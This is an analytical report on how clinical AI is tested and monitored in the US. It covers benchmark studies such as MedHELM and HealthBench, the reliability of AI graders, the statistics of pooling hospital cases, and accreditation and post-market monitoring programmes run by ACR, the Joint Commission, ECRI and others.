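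Earlier political events could have contributed to the change. Republican lawmakers had already written two critical letters. The 2024 election then removed the officials who wanted to support a network, and ended the possibility that federal rules or incentives would bring the laboratories customers. Anderson did not describe this as the reason for the change, and recalled being hopeful about the new administration in early 2025. Still, developers would have been much harder to persuade to pay for a test that the government was no longer likely to encourage.

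The evidence for weak demand is strongest for developers. BeeKeeperAI had a platform, data and CHAI's approval, but no models to test when it opened. The evidence is weaker for hospitals because Anderson relied on conversations with members, and a wealthy hospital that already tests products itself would naturally worry more about the cost of monitoring them. A rural hospital might have given a different answer, though it could not have paid much for the service.

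CHAI also never offered hospitals what they seemed to want most, a comparison of different vendors' claims. Participants at the October 2024 meeting said this would be the most useful thing laboratories could provide. BeeKeeperAI sold tests to one developer at a time and let each keep its result private. Its lack of customers is therefore weak evidence of how many hospitals would use, or help pay for, a public comparison of ten summarisers.

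CHAI's members included some of the country's largest buyers of health AI. Together they could have demanded a published result from a common test, as some buyers of face recognition do. But this would have strengthened the accusation that CHAI was a cartel, so the hospitals would have needed advice on competition law and a test run by somebody who was not selling a rival product.

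## What studies show about current tests of clinical AI, 2025 and 2026

Exam questions remained the usual test of medical language models well after ChatGPT's near-pass in early 2023. In a systematic review in JAMA (January 2025), Bedi and colleagues classified 519 studies of language models in health care, published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5%, about 26 studies, used data from real patient care, while the others used material such as exam questions and invented cases.

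The studies also covered few of the jobs hospitals want done. While 44.5% tested medical knowledge and 19.5% tested diagnosis, only 8.9% (fewer than 50 studies) tested summarisation, and a single study looked at billing codes. Almost all (95.4%) measured accuracy, but just 1.2% checked calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

The reviewers sorted most studies by title and abstract, so some of these shares may be slightly off. Alaa and colleagues found much more use of hospital data, in 40% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years. Both figures can be right, because Alaa and colleagues looked only at well-known papers and included public collections of hospital records that any team can reuse.

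### MedHELM

Bedi also worked on MedHELM, a set of tests designed to fill these gaps. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), published in Nature Medicine, starts from a list of tasks that people do in health care. Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties reviewed a draft of 98 tasks, which the researchers expanded to 121 in 22 subcategories. The researchers assembled 37 benchmarks, with at least one for each subcategory. Thirteen of the benchmarks were new, and 12 of those used electronic health records.

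| Category | Example of a task | Benchmarks | Scores of nine models (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | Sorting patients' messages | 8 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Clinical notes | Writing up a visit | 6 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Decision support | Listing possible diagnoses | 12 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Medical research | Analysing trial data | 6 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Administration | Assigning billing codes | 5 | 0.53 to 0.63 |

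In the table, models scored higher on writing notes than on administrative work. The researchers suggest this is because administrative work uses data the models did not see in training, but the two categories were also scored differently. AI graders rated the answers on all six note-writing benchmarks, while the five administrative benchmarks compared answers with a fixed key. A grader may give a mediocre note 4 out of 5, but a wrong billing code scores zero. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models within a category than for judging which category is safer to automate.

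Fifteen of MedHELM's 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, so a model's result there depends heavily on one dataset. The nine models it tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind those on sale now. MedHELM also tests foundation models rather than finished products. A vendor's summariser adds its own prompts and method of selecting notes, so two products built on the same model could perform quite differently.

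MedHELM is still one of the closest things to a working shared pipeline. Fourteen of its 37 benchmarks are private. To have a model tested on those, researchers submit it to the MedHELM team, which runs it in a secure environment and publishes the score. This resembles NIST's arrangement for face recognition, except that the private patient data came through a partnership with one health system, Stanford's. Testing one model on all 37 benchmarks cost between $805 and $1,850, which a hospital could afford, though the price excludes the work of building the tests.

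The results also give hospitals a reason not to rely on general rankings of language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked at the 86th percentile on general benchmarks but the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o ranked at the 80th and 56th, respectively.

### HealthBench and its professional version

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known recent test of medical conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write its 5,000 realistic scenarios, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The model being tested writes the next reply in a conversation, and the AI model GPT-4.1 grades that reply against criteria written for the conversation. There are about 48,000 criteria in all, roughly ten per conversation.

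Each criterion is worth a set number of points, which is negative for some criteria that cover harmful or misleading content. Suppose a patient describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising an ambulance, 5 for asking about breathlessness and 5 for explaining why the case is urgent. It deducts 6 for suggesting an unproven remedy. A reply that advises the ambulance, asks about breathlessness and suggests the remedy scores (10 + 5 − 6)/20, or 45%.

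HealthBench scores have risen quickly. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2%. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the same two models scored 0.0% and 46.2%. On criteria that at least two physicians had validated, they scored 88.7% and 95.7%, and a smaller version of GPT-5 scored 96.5%, which leaves little room for that test to separate good models.

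Average scores can hide unreliable behaviour, which matters because a patient who gets a single reply may get a bad one. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average performance, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

#### Tests for clinicians' questions

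HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations written by physicians in 50 countries. The cases include requests for advice on care, documentation and research, along with attempts to make the model fail. Since longer replies have more chances to satisfy a rubric, the official score adjusts for length.

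Vellum collected scores on this test of 63.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for OpenAI's Sol and 56.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both companies have since released newer models. The top three scores are too close to rank the models with confidence. If we assume that scores on individual cases had a standard deviation of 30 points, each model's average over the 525 cases would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way.

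OpenAI chose the cases, recruited the doctors and selected its own model as HealthBench's original grader. It also uses both tests to assess ChatGPT's health answers, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. *MDIA* warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models also issues the benchmark. The rankings show no obvious favouritism, since one of Anthropic's models narrowly beat one of OpenAI's. More likely, OpenAI will learn to do well on the qualities its own rubrics reward, while a hospital may care about others.

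MedHELM's researchers think the original HealthBench rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious replies, which suit a chatbot advising patients on its own better than an assistant working with a busy doctor. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes the rubrics for having no formal link to the strength of medical evidence, which leaves it unclear why one criterion is worth more than another. It instead generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. That would make the reasons for each mark easier to trace, but would help less with patients who have several illnesses with conflicting guidelines.

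The wording of the criteria is another problem. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used AI to look for faults in HealthBench Professional's criteria. It flagged 29.6% for bundling several requirements and 65.4% as rigid or poorly matched to what they were meant to measure. If one criterion covers both a blood test and a dose reduction, a reply with only one of them gets no credit when the criterion requires both and full credit when it accepts either. The percentages are uncertain because the number of criteria flagged as bundled depended strongly on which AI model did the checking.

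These tests need to be adapted for other countries, not just translated. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), physicians reviewed and edited AI drafts that adapted HealthBench cases to Japan. The finished set has 80 cases. The reviewers dropped one case, which was about translation, because it had no sensible Japanese equivalent. Most reviewers saw only drafts that an earlier physician had already corrected, so their high rate of approval is weak evidence of how well AI could do the job alone.

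HealthBench also evaluates only the model's reply. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes, gives an AI agent 100 cases in a simulated record system, where it has to find information, place orders and document its work. The cases contain 670 checkpoints in total. A case counts as a success only if the agent passes all of that case's checkpoints, a strict rule that suits work in which one missed step can undo the rest. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per case, an agent that passed each one 95% of the time would complete only about 71% of cases.

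Buyers who want a single number can use Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which combines several benchmarks and weights them using data on the tasks in health care jobs. The weights reflect an average workplace, so a hospital buying only a summariser should look at the parts about long records and invented facts. In the overall score, strong medical knowledge could make up for weakness in those areas.

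### How well AI graders agree with clinicians

Tests on this scale depend on AI graders, and the evidence for them is mixed. MedHELM uses a jury of three language models to score accuracy, completeness and clarity. Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the same answers, and the jury's intraclass correlation with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians.

The researchers describe this as higher than the agreement between clinicians. But with only 56 answers, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, which is too large to show which is higher. BERTScore, a simple program that measures how similar an answer's wording is to a reference answer, reached 0.44. The jury may judge medical content better than BERTScore does, but this sample does not show that. The answers also came from only two of the 13 benchmarks the jury grades.

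An AI grader in the PDSQI-9 work did much better, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818, perhaps partly because the researchers had deliberately produced both good and bad summaries. Intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If those differences have a variance of 1.0 and grading error has a variance of 0.25, the correlation is 1.0/1.25, or 0.80. With the same graders and much more similar summaries, the variance in quality might fall to 0.2, and the correlation would then be 0.2/0.45, or 0.44. A hospital comparing two competent products is grading similar summaries, so reliability measured on a mixture of good and bad ones will overstate the reliability it can expect.

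AI graders seem to agree more closely with physicians when they check specific criteria. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared two AI graders with physicians. The grader that judged each answer as a whole had a correlation of 0.26 with the physicians' scores, while the one that checked a list of criteria reached 0.54. The study used two physicians, and its significance levels imply only about 50 cases, but the result makes sense because judging whether a reply mentions a drug interaction leaves less to opinion than judging how good the reply is. The Decoder reports a similar finding from OpenAI, whose grader agreed with doctors on HealthBench about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

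Matching the level of agreement among doctors is a weak standard when they disagree a lot. Averaging several doctors' scores, the usual remedy, cancels some of their individual errors. Averaging AI graders' scores may cancel fewer, because the models learned from similar text. MedHELM found that scores remained highly correlated when models were swapped in and out of the jury, and every version of the jury picked the same best and worst models on 12 of 13 datasets. This shows that the jury is consistent, but it would look equally consistent if all its members overlooked the same kind of mistake.

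AI graders are therefore reasonable for screening out weak products, but they are much less proven at detecting rare, serious errors. A grader's scores can match doctors' scores on hundreds of ordinary summaries even if it misses the one that omits an allergy. Testers would have to measure detection of such errors separately by adding them to good summaries and counting how many the grader catches.

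### Stress tests, contamination and saturation

A model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research tested six models on multiple-choice questions from JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), each pairing a short case with a medical image. They then changed the questions in ways that should have had a predictable effect.

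| Change to the questions | Number of questions | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the image, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image, NEJM questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Swap in an image that supports a different answer | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The third row covers 175 questions that clinicians had agreed nobody could answer without the image. Without it, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored about 37%, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. A hospital would want it to refuse, but the benchmark counts a refusal as an error.

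To find out where the extra marks came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%. With images, the same change made the questions easier, and accuracy rose to 90.9%. The original options had evidently given the model clues. It may have memorised some questions, many of which are online, or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together in exams.

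Some of the other results are weaker. Without an image, GPT-5 got ten fewer answers right out of 175 after the options were shuffled, and part of that drop could be chance. The researchers acknowledge that the swapped images may simply have been harder to read. The prompt also required models to reply only with an option, so they had little opportunity to say that the image was missing. A doctor forced to guess might also beat 20% by choosing common diseases. The study is good evidence that these benchmark scores overstate how well models read images, but it does not show how often the same models would guess in a clinic that allowed them to decline.

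Three clinicians also scored what each benchmark requires. They judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text, which fits the small drop in the first row, and that NEJM questions needed both reasoning and careful reading of the image. A buyer would therefore learn little about a radiology product from a high JAMA score. GPT-5 was 14 points ahead of the older GPT-4o on the NEJM questions, but not on writing chest X-ray reports, a task closer to radiologists' work. On a standard measure of the share of findings matched in those reports, GPT-5 scored 0.140, GPT-4o 0.153 and MedVERSA, a specialised model, 0.273.

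Models have also shown fragile behaviour in text-only tests. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added contradictory information to 40 cases. In five of them (12.5%, with an uncertainty range of about 4% to 27%), GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement that Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max kept. All four models were equally robust in recognising which cases were urgent.

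Testers could adapt this method to the hospital's two summarisers. They could delete the blood results from a record and check whether the summary still includes any, or add a second note with a conflicting drug dose and check whether the summary mentions the conflict.

#### When a public test stops being useful

The older exam sets are affected by contamination, where test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data, and by saturation, where scores get so high that the test no longer separates models. MedHELM reports that the best models now score about 99% on MedQA. At that level, a difference between two models may be due to a few questions with faulty answer keys.

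Even before saturation, MedQA scores were a poor guide to performance on hospital notes. Alaa and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and five medical models on both the exam questions and matching hospital notes. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about zero. Seven models are too few to rule out a relationship, but within this group, choosing by exam score would have worked no better than choosing at random. MedQA also contained more questions about diagnosis, and fewer about treatment, than real notes called for. Its short cases left out most of the irrelevant detail found in real records.

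Test builders can keep a benchmark useful in several ways. *LiveMedBench* keeps adding recent cases, which cannot have been in models' training data. MedHELM keeps some datasets private and can compare a model's results on them with its results on public ones, though a gap might mean either that the model was trained on the public cases or that the private cases are harder. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for test builders to define what they are measuring and justify how their tasks measure it. Alaa and colleagues want hospitals' checks of benchmarks to be used in a public ranking. Each of these takes continuing work after publication, which research grants seldom fund.

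### Microsoft's diagnostic system against doctors

The strongest published results for medical AI come from a more realistic kind of test, in which the system works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on this kind of test. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that on very hard NEJM cases, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

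The study improved on an earlier version, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, in which King and Nori (2025) reported that MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of NEJM cases. The 21 doctors in that comparison scored 19.9%, but they had no access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out. The new study gave doctors reference materials, which made the comparison fairer, and added emergency cases, which partly answered the objection that the system had been tested only on rare cases. The system still had a large lead after both changes.

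These results are impressive, and the simulation tests the ability to decide what to ask next, which exam questions leave out. But it doesn't measure how well a system handles real patients, who forget symptoms, contradict themselves and describe pain badly. Published cases have diagnoses notable enough to publish, so a test built from them cannot show how often a system would send healthy people for unnecessary scans. The doctors were also generalists, whereas a hospital would usually bring in specialists for the hardest cases.

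Hospitals would also mostly use such a system to advise doctors, so its benefit would depend on whether doctors followed its advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. A test that compares the system with doctors cannot measure this. A correct diagnosis also does not guarantee that the patient recovers. A trial that gave some clinics the system and others ordinary care, then compared delays, unnecessary tests and patients' health, would address most of these gaps.

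### The record of cleared devices

Few AI products have been through a trial like that, even among those the FDA has reviewed. In a review for PLOS Digital Health, Lunde (2026) searched for evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Lunde found registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and follow them forward in time, for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve had posted results. Only three devices (0.2%) had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

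The other 1,354 devices may still be effective. Most AI devices analyse images, and comparison with experts' measurements may be enough to test a program that measures the size of a heart chamber. Lunde had to link devices to trials through public databases, so the search would miss a trial registered under another product name. But even if it missed nine out of ten outcome studies, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of devices.

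A study in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025 examined 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation, and most involved products with no reported clinical validation. Better testing would plausibly have caught some of these faults earlier, but the study could not prove this, because makers that skip clinical validation may also differ in other ways. A recall can also be a minor software fix, and a device with no recall may have faults that nobody has looked for.

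Summarisers that fall outside the FDA's definition of a device will not appear in either count, and hospitals have no clearance record or recall list to check for them.

### Why hospitals need to pool their cases

Rare errors are the main statistical reason for hospitals to test together. Suppose a hospital checks 300 summaries and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly this upper limit. For a product that writes 50,000 summaries a year, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 500 serious errors.

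To show that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases without one. At 11 minutes each, that would take physicians about 550 hours, or about 55 hours per hospital if ten hospitals shared the work.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper limit for all patients | Upper limit for a group making up one tenth of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (one hospital) | 1% | 9.5% |
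| 3,000 (ten hospitals) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 30,000 (100 hospitals) | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The last column shows that an overall result is weak evidence about smaller groups. If one patient in ten needs an interpreter, the ten hospitals will have checked only about 300 of those patients' summaries, and the limit for them is still about 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take 30,000 summaries if the hospitals collected ordinary cases. It would be much less work for each hospital to select 300 patients who need an interpreter, which would give the group its own 3,000 cases.

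The ten hospitals' cases can be pooled only if all ten run the same version of the product on the same task and agree on what counts as a serious error. If five of them do not count a missing allergy as serious, their 1,500 clean results are not evidence about missing allergies, and the upper limit on the rate of that error is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Graders who overlook errors also weaken the result. If they notice only 70% of serious errors, finding none in 3,000 cases supports an upper limit of about 0.14%.

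Cases from the same hospital also tend to resemble each other, because its doctors share templates and habits. A correlation of 0.01 between cases at the same hospital would make 3,000 cases from ten hospitals as informative as about 750 independent ones, and raise the limit to roughly 0.4%. Testers would learn more from 100 hospitals with 30 cases each than from ten with 300 each.

The pooled limit also describes the average across hospitals. If nine hospitals had almost no serious errors but the tenth, with an unusual record system, had a rate of 0.5%, there would still be about a 22% chance that the tenth hospital's 300 cases contained no serious error. A hospital whose records differ greatly from the others' would need to check more of its own cases.

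Comparing two products takes even more cases. Testers would need about 4,700 summaries from each of two summarisers to have an 80% chance of detecting that one makes serious errors in 1% of cases and the other in 0.5%. A single hospital is unlikely to have its doctors read 9,400 summaries before buying software, but forty hospitals could read 235 each if they first agreed on the cases, the rubric and the definition of a serious error.

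## US programmes run by societies, accreditors, hospitals and states, 2025 and 2026

No single body took over the work CHAI had planned for its laboratories. Professional societies, accreditors, health systems, federal agencies and states now run their own programmes. Some test products on patient records, some review how hospital staff choose, install and check AI tools, and others measure how products perform once clinicians are using them. A hospital choosing between two summarisers could get help from several of these programmes, but it could not learn from any of them which product is better.

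### The JAMA Summit report

In October 2025 JAMA published a report by Derek Angus and colleagues on what better evaluation would require. The report, which grew out of a meeting the journal had held a year earlier, sorts health AI into clinical tools such as sepsis alerts, tools sold directly to consumers, tools for business operations, and hybrids such as software that writes up a visit. Many of these tools can affect patients' health but reach them without FDA review. For instance, a scheduling program that double-books patients predicted to miss their appointments could make those who do come wait longer for care.

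Angus and colleagues made four recommendations:

1. Developers, health systems, regulators, clinicians and patients should all take part in managing a tool, from its design through its years in use.
2. They need better methods for evaluating and monitoring tools, which work quickly enough to keep up with the products.
3. The country needs shared data and a research network that can show how a tool affects health in different settings.
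4. Governments and buyers should create incentives for all this, through regulation, funding and the market.

The second and third recommendations follow from the argument that testing software alone cannot establish whether patients benefit, because a tool's effect depends on who uses it, how they were trained and where they work. A health system could instead introduce a summariser ward by ward in random order, then compare missed allergies and doctors' time on wards with and without it. This would cost little more than an ordinary launch if the hospital already recorded both outcomes.

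The report gives less guidance on who must act first. Sharing responsibility makes sense when designing a tool, but it does not settle who pays for a test that nobody volunteers to run. Lunde blames the shortage of outcome studies on misaligned financial incentives and the difficulty of organising multicentre trials. Shared responsibility would not remove either obstacle without money or a legal requirement.

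### Accreditation and a registry in radiology

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional society for radiologists, has gone furthest. It had a head start because it already accredited facilities that use CT, MRI and other scanners, and thousands of facilities sent data to its registries.

In mid-2024 the American College of Radiology started ARCH-AI, a scheme that recognises facilities for how they manage AI. Each facility attests that it has an AI oversight committee, an inventory of its AI tools, security checks, and procedures for choosing, testing and monitoring products. According to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, the scheme included 22 health systems with 965 facilities between them, and more than 50 other systems were in the pipeline.

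ACR's *Site Attestation Information* requires a documented process for local experts to assess a model on local data before long-term use. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) explain in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* that the criteria are deliberately not prescriptive, so that facilities can adapt them. One facility could therefore check 50 scans and another 2,000, and both could truthfully attest that they had tested the product. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* proposes more uniform reporting, modelled on the antibiogram, a hospital's table of which antibiotics work against its local bacteria. The AI version would list each model's accuracy, false alarms and alert volume by scanner, protocol and patient group, so hospitals that kept such a table could at least compare theirs with one another.

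On 1 December 2026 the college announced a formal accreditation programme, which will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027. The programme will assess governance, security, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). It builds on a practice guideline that the college wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The guideline covers everyone who installs imaging AI or uses its results, including technologists, physicists and IT staff, according to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*.

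Accreditation should be more demanding than attestation if reviewers check what facilities report about themselves. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reported earlier that the college expected to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation was in place, and that it would need enough qualified peer reviewers. Finding them may be hard, since even the College of American Pathologists sent out many volunteer inspectors without recent training.

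The programme will cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device, which could include language tools. It will examine the facility rather than the product, so an accredited department may have chosen its AI carefully and still be using a mediocre product.

#### How the Assess-AI registry measures performance

ACR's registry, Assess-AI, measures how AI products perform in use. For example, a hospital might use a program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. For each scan, the hospital sends the registry the program's result, the radiologist's report with identifying details removed, and data such as the scanner model. A language model extracts from the report whether the radiologist found a bleed. The registry then calculates concordance, the share of scans on which the program's result matched the radiologist's finding.

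Staff can investigate a disagreement by opening the scan, the report and the AI result together at the hospital, where they can re-identify the patient. They can also sort results by scanner and software version, so if agreement falls just after a scanner upgrade, they can start by checking whether the upgrade is the cause.

Pooling makes such changes much easier to see. A hospital that does 400 head scans a month and usually has 95% concordance has a margin of error of about 2 points, so a fall to 93% could easily be chance. If 20 such hospitals installed the same update, their 8,000 scans would have a margin of about half a point, and the same fall would be unlikely to be chance.

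Concordance is a weak measure of accuracy, though. If only 5% of scans show a bleed, a program that never reported one would still agree with the radiologists 95% of the time. The registry also reports how often each finding occurs, which helps readers spot this. A harder problem is that the radiologist may have seen the program's result before writing the report. If the program misses a bleed and the radiologist then overlooks it, the registry records agreement, and nobody investigates because staff review only the disagreements. An occasional second reading of cases where both agreed would catch some of these errors.

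Coombs and colleagues also point out that a product's alerts are less reliable where the condition is rarer than it was in the maker's study, which often surprises people. If a program catches 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of other scans, 69% of its alerts are right where 20% of patients have a bleed, but only 32% are right where 5% do. ACR reports that it has added a calculator to its public catalogue of cleared AI products so that hospitals can estimate their false alarms before buying.

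ACR charges participants a one-time $500 fee to join its family of registries and bills for some of the services that run through its software, though the software is free to install. A facility sees its own results, and a health system sees those of all its facilities. ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes a national dashboard with anonymised data from every participant, and AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry* explains that a site can compare its tool with pooled results from others using AI for the same purpose. These comparisons are for participants, so a hospital outside the registry cannot look up a named product's record when choosing what to buy, unlike with NIST's face recognition results.

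#### Software that drafts radiology reports

In mid-2026 the college was working on extending the registry to foundation models that draft whole radiology reports. This would be the registry's first real test of clinical text, but its present method would not transfer well. The method compares the software's output with the radiologist's signed report, which is no longer an independent opinion when the software wrote the first draft. Concordance would be perfect if a radiologist signed every draft without reading it.

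ACR is also a founding member of the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which radiologists grade report-drafting models on cases the developers cannot see in advance. It is one of the few US efforts in which an outside group scores competing generative models on the same clinical material. Its narrow subject makes this feasible, since radiologists can check a drafted report against the scan.

The FDA has also awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a jury of language models that grades AI-written radiology reports, using 1 million exams (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Doctors will still have to check the jury's scores against their own, including on reports with planted errors. Cognita also develops software that drafts such reports, so the FDA will want outsiders to repeat the validation before it relies on the method.

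### The American Heart Association's laboratory

The American Heart Association's assessment laboratory comes closest to what CHAI first proposed, because it tests products, specifically AI that predicts cardiovascular risk or disease. The association runs it with Dandelion Health, a company that holds de-identified records from several health systems, including Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, Texas Health Resources and Sanford Health in the Midwest.

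Developers have their algorithms tested on patients they did not choose, at sites with different populations. A cardiology society also has a better claim than a software company to decide which errors matter. In 2023 Dandelion ran a pilot that checked electrocardiogram algorithms for bias, and charitable foundations paid for it instead of developers. It is unclear whether the newer laboratory will publish bad results, or whether it can keep costs to developers low. BeeKeeperAI, which charged developers, opened with no models to test.

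Dandelion also sells access to its data to companies that build AI. If a developer has trained a model on records from the same hospitals, the test score will probably overstate the model's performance. The laboratory can deal with this by reserving for testing a group of patients whose records it never licenses, and by stating in each report whether the developer was a Dandelion customer.

As with BeeKeeperAI's tests, none of this would help the hospital choose a summariser.

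### The Joint Commission, URAC and the Consumer Technology Association

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits or certifies more than 22,000 US health care organisations, and CHAI published guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. Its seven parts cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a product, check it locally where they can, and monitor it more closely when an error could do more harm. The two organisations promised more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

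Many hospitals do need the reminder to test their models. Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) found from a 2023 survey that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias. But the guidance does not provide a statistician to hospitals that test nothing because they lack one.

The commission's main advantage is that many hospitals rely on its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments, so they would have to follow any AI rule it added to its accreditation standard. Its AI guidance is voluntary for now, but that may change if the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, takes an interest. *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (Landi, 2026) reports that clinical AI has become a top strategic priority for CMS and that questions about evidence, safety and human oversight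 remain open.

URAC, a non-profit that accredits pharmacies, health plans and other organisations, opened an AI accreditation in 2025, with one track for developers and another for organisations that use AI. The developer track is unusual because most of the other programmes leave vendors out or test one product at a time. Accreditation could show a hospital that the maker of a summariser has a sound procedure for checking updates, which the hospital could hardly discover alone. Applicants pay for accreditation, as they do for most kinds. PIP's implants showed that a product can differ greatly from well-kept paperwork, so the value of URAC's accreditation depends on whether its reviewers ever run the software.

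The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade association of technology companies, issued a standard on predictive health AI in 2025 that describes how developers should verify and validate a product. CHAI's laboratories lacked a named standard like this one, which buyers could write into contracts. The standard covers only predictive tools, and it specifies a method that each developer still applies to its own data. Companies that sell AI have an obvious interest in a standard they can meet, though the formal process for American national standards requires that other groups have a say.

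### Help for small hospitals and for researchers

The Health AI Partnership offers small providers expert advice as well as documents. Under its hub-and-spoke arrangement, specialists at Duke and other well-staffed institutions advise clinics and hospitals that have nobody trained to test AI. The specialists help staff decide what to measure, find test cases, question the vendor and set a rule for switching the tool off.

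A few hours with a specialist who had already tested summarisers might help the hospital in our example more than any certificate. The specialist could, for instance, suggest planting the same ten errors in the records given to both products.

The programme's small size limits its reach. The US has more than 1,300 critical access hospitals, the small rural hospitals that Medicare pays under special rules, and reaching them all in groups of five, like the first, would take about 270 rounds. The hub could help far more places by publishing its test cases and vendors' answers, but the clinics' contracts might forbid publishing some of this material.

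The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, tried something different with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Their pilots took real NIH projects and looked at what stopped researchers from checking their AI systems properly. NIH (2026) reports four problems:

- Researchers had no clear, standard guidance for developing and deploying AI.
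- They had no consistent way to bring their work into line with ethical, technical and assurance standards.
- They relied on custom-built tools because few shared ones were available.
- Building and maintaining the systems took more effort than they could sustain as projects grew.

NIH and MITRE recommended a permanent laboratory, called CORAL, which would work with research teams and turn the results into playbooks, benchmarks and testing methods. It would support researchers but have no role in certifying products for hospitals, so despite its name it would do little of what CHAI meant by an assurance laboratory. The pilots are still informative, because research groups at or funded by the NIH have more technical staff than most hospitals. If these groups write their own test software because there is nothing to share, a community hospital has little chance of doing better.

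### Monitoring after a hospital starts using a product

In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. RAPS' *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the American Hospital Association wanted standards matched to each device's risk, while device makers told the agency to rely on existing quality rules. The FDA has since funded an attempt to measure this performance.

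Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical devices, announced the contract on 18 November 2026 at a conference in Las Vegas. He said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build a framework for measuring AI devices over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

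*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Clinical AI Advisory Group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data, and that ECRI will publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so the first full year of results is unlikely before 2028. Yesil calls this a nationwide, real-time surveillance system. Schabacker described it more modestly, and a group of volunteer hospitals with a year of data sounds to me like a pilot.

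The public dashboards would be an advance, since no other US programme promises open figures on how AI devices perform in hospitals. They would be more useful if they named products, because average figures for sepsis alerts could show researchers that a problem exists but not show buyers which alert to avoid. ECRI will also have to decide what counts as a correct answer, as Mass General Brigham's three definitions of sepsis illustrate. The hospitals that volunteer will probably have spare staff and give devices more attention than usual.

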